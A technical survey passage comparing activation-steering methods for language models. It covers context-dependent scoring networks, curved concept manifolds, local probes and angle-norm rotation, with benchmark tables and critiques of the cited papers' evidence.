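SVF also coordinates several layers by using one scoring network for ten of them. It rescales the activations from these layers, projects them to 64 dimensions with one shared matrix, and corrects each layer with its own scale and shift. The scoring network has a single hidden layer of 64 units. During steering, SVF adds the gradient at four of the ten layers.

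Average accuracy on seven concepts was 87.2% in Llama-2-7b-chat, compared with 61.9% for the mean difference at one layer. In Qwen3-14b, the figures were 85.1% and 66.3%. The table gives averages for the Llama model, and its last column is the share of questions for which steering moved the logits toward the intended answer.

| Method | Accuracy | Moved the intended way |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 52.0% | – |
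| Mean difference, one layer | 61.9% | 53.5% |
| Mean differences, several layers | 64.3% | 54.4% |
| SVF, one layer | 68.4% | 62.9% |
| SVF, several layers trained separately | 71.6% | 64.4% |
| SVF, several layers with a shared space | 87.2% | 82.2% |
| BiPO, a fixed vector trained on preferred answers | 59.9% | 62.9% |
| RED, a trained scaling and shift at every layer | 74.2% | 60.0% |

Steering with the mean difference at several layers instead of one adds only 2.4 points. Replacing the mean difference with SVF at one layer adds 6.5 points, about a quarter of the full gain of 25.3. SVF also trains a classifier, so these 6.5 points don't measure the effect of context dependence alone. The shared space adds the most, 15.6 points. Its effect is clearest for narcissism, where both versions of SVF without the shared space reach 50.2% accuracy and the full method reaches 90.2%.

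### Does the gain come from context dependence?

Li and colleagues also replaced the scoring network with a linear one, which makes the direction nearly constant within each layer. Accuracy on three concepts fell from 88.5% to 51.0%. They take this as evidence for nonlinear geometry, but the plain mean difference reached 65.0% on the same concepts, so the linear version is a poor representative of fixed directions. A fairer control would average SVF's gradients over the training texts and add the resulting fixed vectors at the same four layers. Small design choices also affect accuracy a lot. It fell to 53.8% without the correction for each layer.

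The multiple-choice format may exaggerate SVF's advantage. For five of the seven concepts, the mean difference moved about half of the questions the intended way. On interest in science, it raised accuracy from 48.2% to 78.4% but moved only 49.8% of the questions the intended way. A vector that favoured one answer letter could produce this pattern. It would help on the half of the questions where that letter is right, and it would raise accuracy if the unsteered model strongly favoured the other letter. SVF may do better partly because it learns which letter matches the behaviour in each question, which depends on the context but has little to do with how the model represents the concept.

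Open-ended answers avoid the problem of letters. GPT-4.1 rated them on a scale of 1 to 4, and the averages for Llama were 2.20 without steering, 2.23 for the mean difference, 2.82 for BiPO and 2.86 for SVF. For Qwen, BiPO scored 3.10 and SVF 3.11. BiPO adds the same vector everywhere, so a well-trained fixed direction can match a varying one on this measure. But when steering toward wealth-seeking, BiPO put remarks about wealth into 24% of answers to unrelated factual questions, while SVF put them into none. Li and colleagues did not run this test on the mean difference.

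The best evidence for context dependence comes from an experiment that changed only how often SVF recomputed its direction. The average rating for four behaviours was 2.01 without steering, 2.64 when SVF recomputed the direction at every token, 2.49 at every second token and 2.30 at every fourth. Using directions up to three tokens old therefore removed more than half of the gain from steering. This suggests that the best direction changes from token to token, though the change may reflect which words fit next as much as any shift in the concept's representation.

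### Two concepts at once

To steer toward two concepts, Li and colleagues combine their scores, f₁ and f₂, with a soft minimum:

g = −τ log(e^(−f₁/τ) + e^(−f₂/τ)).

For small τ, g is close to the lower of the two scores, so it is high only if both concepts are present. Its gradient is a weighted average of the two scores' gradients, with more weight on the lower score. For scores of 2 and 0 with τ = 1, the weights are 12% and 88%.

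On three combinations of two or three concepts, SVF averaged 75.8%, 80.6% and 78.4% accuracy, compared with 51.8%, 70.0% and 69.8% for the mean difference. But it beat RED by only 0.6, 2.4 and 0.4 points. Combining concepts still caused interference. Accuracy on interest in science was 96.2% when SVF steered toward it alone and 74.2% when SVF also steered toward wealth-seeking. The paper does not compare the soft minimum with adding the two gradients, so the soft minimum's contribution is unclear.

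SVF needs 400 labelled questions per concept for training and another 100 for choosing the layers and strength. The scoring network and projection have only about 270,000 parameters, and computing the gradient doesn't require backpropagating through the language model. Recomputing it at every token can still make SVF slower than other methods. The extra data and computation don't always improve accuracy. In Qwen, the mean difference was slightly more accurate than SVF on power-seeking, 87.6% against 85.4%, and almost equal on interest in science.

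### Local probes for a model's estimate of an average

When a concept has a numerical value, researchers can let the direction vary with that value. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, such as one with mean 500 and standard deviation 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. The researchers treat these probabilities as the model's belief about the mean and standard deviation.

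As the mean varied from 300 to 700, the activations followed a smooth curve. Varying the standard deviation gave another curve, roughly perpendicular to the first. Adding the two effects did not reproduce the activations when both values changed, so there was an interaction term.

At each layer, Sarfati and colleagues trained linear probes for nine values of the mean, spaced 50 apart. The probes identified the right value with 87% accuracy in the first layer and 99% in the last. Each value had its own probe vector, and these vectors changed smoothly as the mean increased. A probe that separated 300 from 350 also worked for nearby pairs of values but was less accurate for more distant pairs.

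The researchers attribute this to curvature, but the threshold could also explain it. A probe that separates 300 from 350 has its threshold near 325, so it would put both 400 and 450 on the upper side even if all the activations lay on a straight line. Resetting the threshold for each pair would distinguish the two explanations. The gradual change in the probe vectors is better evidence of curvature, since probes trained on activations along a straight line would tend to point along that line.

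To steer the model's estimate from 300 to 500, the researchers added half the difference between the mean activations for 700 and 300. The mean of the output moved as intended, but its spread became much too large. Moving along a smooth curve through the centroids for intermediate values kept the spread close to 100. Combining the local probe vectors with gradually changing weights also preserved the spread, but only between about 300 and 500.

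In theory, the straight path would work if the model's logits exactly matched those of a normal distribution. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 100, the logit of the number y is −(y − μ)²/20,000 plus a constant. Averaging these logits for means of 300 and 700 gives −(y − 500)²/20,000 plus another constant, which is exactly right for a mean of 500. At the final layer, averaging two activations averages their logits, apart from the rescaling step. The model's logits probably depart from this form for numbers far from the mean, so the curve may reflect the model's approximation rather than the concept of a mean.

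The method requires activations at many known values, which are easy to generate for number lists but hard to obtain for most concepts in ordinary text. The probes take little compute. A single linear probe is enough to distinguish two values.

### Steering along a curve of concepts

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to weekdays, months, letters and ages. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activations at layer 28 for each correct answer. They then reduced these averages to 64 dimensions and fitted a smooth curve, called a spline, through them.

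On the earlier weekday circle of radius 1, the straight path from Monday to Thursday passes close to the centre. Steering along the circle instead reaches (0.22, 0.97) at the halfway point, between Tuesday and Wednesday. The curved path is 2.69 long, compared with 1.95 for the straight one, and its direction turns by 154 degrees.

The model's outputs changed accordingly. Along the curve, the probability moved from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight path, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and unrelated words sometimes became more probable than any day. To measure this, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve through the model's ordinary output distributions and added up the distance from that curve during steering:

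| Concept | Straight path | Along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The researchers also worked backwards from the output, searching for activations that would make it follow its own curve. The resulting paths were closer to the activation curve than a straight line was, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages. This makes it less likely that the curve is a by-product of the fitting method. But they searched only 32 of the 64 dimensions used to fit the curve, which limits how far the paths could differ from it.

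The paper describes each steering method as a shortest path under some measure of distance. Under ordinary distance, the paths are straight lines. If the measure treats steps as longer where natural activations are rare, the paths follow the curve. The backwards search corresponds to measuring a step by how much it changes the output. For small steps, this measure is essentially the sensitivity matrix G from Shafran and Geva's formula, restricted to the words for the concept.

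Steering can also follow a surface instead of a curve. When the model learned a 5 × 5 grid of words from a random walk, as in the experiment by Park, Lee and colleagues, steering along the fitted surface changed either the row or the column with little effect on the other.

Two features of the experiments limit the conclusions. They intervened at layer 28 of 32, close to the end of the model, whereas Gupta and colleagues found that moving around the weekday circle at layer 2 changed the output in steps. The intervention also replaced the whole activation with a point on the curve, which discards any other information at that position. This does little harm when the model only has to name a day, but it could ruin a longer answer.

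Fitting the curve requires labelled prompts for every value and knowledge of how the values are arranged. Once it is fitted, steering takes almost no computation. The curve improves on a straight line only at intermediate points, because both paths end at the same centroid. Adding the difference between the Monday and Thursday centroids is therefore enough to turn Monday into Thursday.

### Rotating an activation instead of adding a vector

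Some methods keep one concept direction but vary how they move an activation toward it. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separate the effect of steering on an activation's angle from its effect on the activation's length. Let s be the mean difference with length 1. An activation x of length r is then

x = r(c·s + √(1 − c²)·v),

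where c is its cosine with s, and v is the direction of the part of x perpendicular to s.

Adding a fixed vector changes c by different amounts at different tokens. With s = (1, 0), adding 5s to (0, 10) gives a cosine of 0.45, while adding it to (0, 5) gives 0.71. Rotation instead sets the cosine to a chosen value γ and keeps the length:

y = r(γ·s + √(1 − γ²)·v).

For γ = 0.6, (0, 10) becomes (6, 8) and (0, 5) becomes (3, 4). A third method, matched addition, adds to each token's activation the multiple of s that gives the same cosine. It turns (0, 10) into (7.5, 10), which points the same way as (6, 8) but is 25% longer than the original.

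Aparin and Gaintseva tested these methods on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Rescaling the activations to length 1 changed the accuracy of linear probes by less than one percentage point. Probes that used only the original length were close to chance, so the information about these concepts is in the angle.

The length affected the quality of the text instead. After rotating activations to a chosen cosine, the researchers made them up to 20% longer. The table compares perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well, and the change in the intended behaviour:

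| Cosine γ | Perplexity, original length | Perplexity, 20% longer | Behaviour, original length | Behaviour, 20% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ×1.10 | ×1.12 | +1.6 points | +0.8 points |
| 0.3 | ×1.71 | ×1.69 | +6.0 points | +6.0 points |
| 0.5 | ×7.98 | ×6.21 | +6.7 points | +7.3 points |
| 0.7 | ×151.8 | ×83.5 | +3.5 points | +4.8 points |

The extra length matters most at steering strengths that few people would want to use. At a cosine of 0.7, it reduces perplexity by a factor of 1.8, but perplexity is still 83.5 times normal. At 0.3, where steering already has most of its effect, the extra length makes almost no difference.

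Extra length may help a steered activation by limiting the influence of later layers that respond badly to it. These layers add their results to the residual stream, and the same addition changes a longer vector's direction less. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest instead that a longer activation has more room for information besides the concept, but the next layer rescales its input, so it works with practically the same vector whatever the length.

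Rotation needs no training beyond computing the mean difference, which the researchers did with 256 pairs of texts, and it adds only a few dot products per token. It can't correct a concept direction that is wrong for the context, because it always moves activations toward the same direction s. It makes the steering strength more even across tokens, but at moderate strengths, adding a fixed vector improved the intended behaviour about as much as rotating every activation by a fixed angle.
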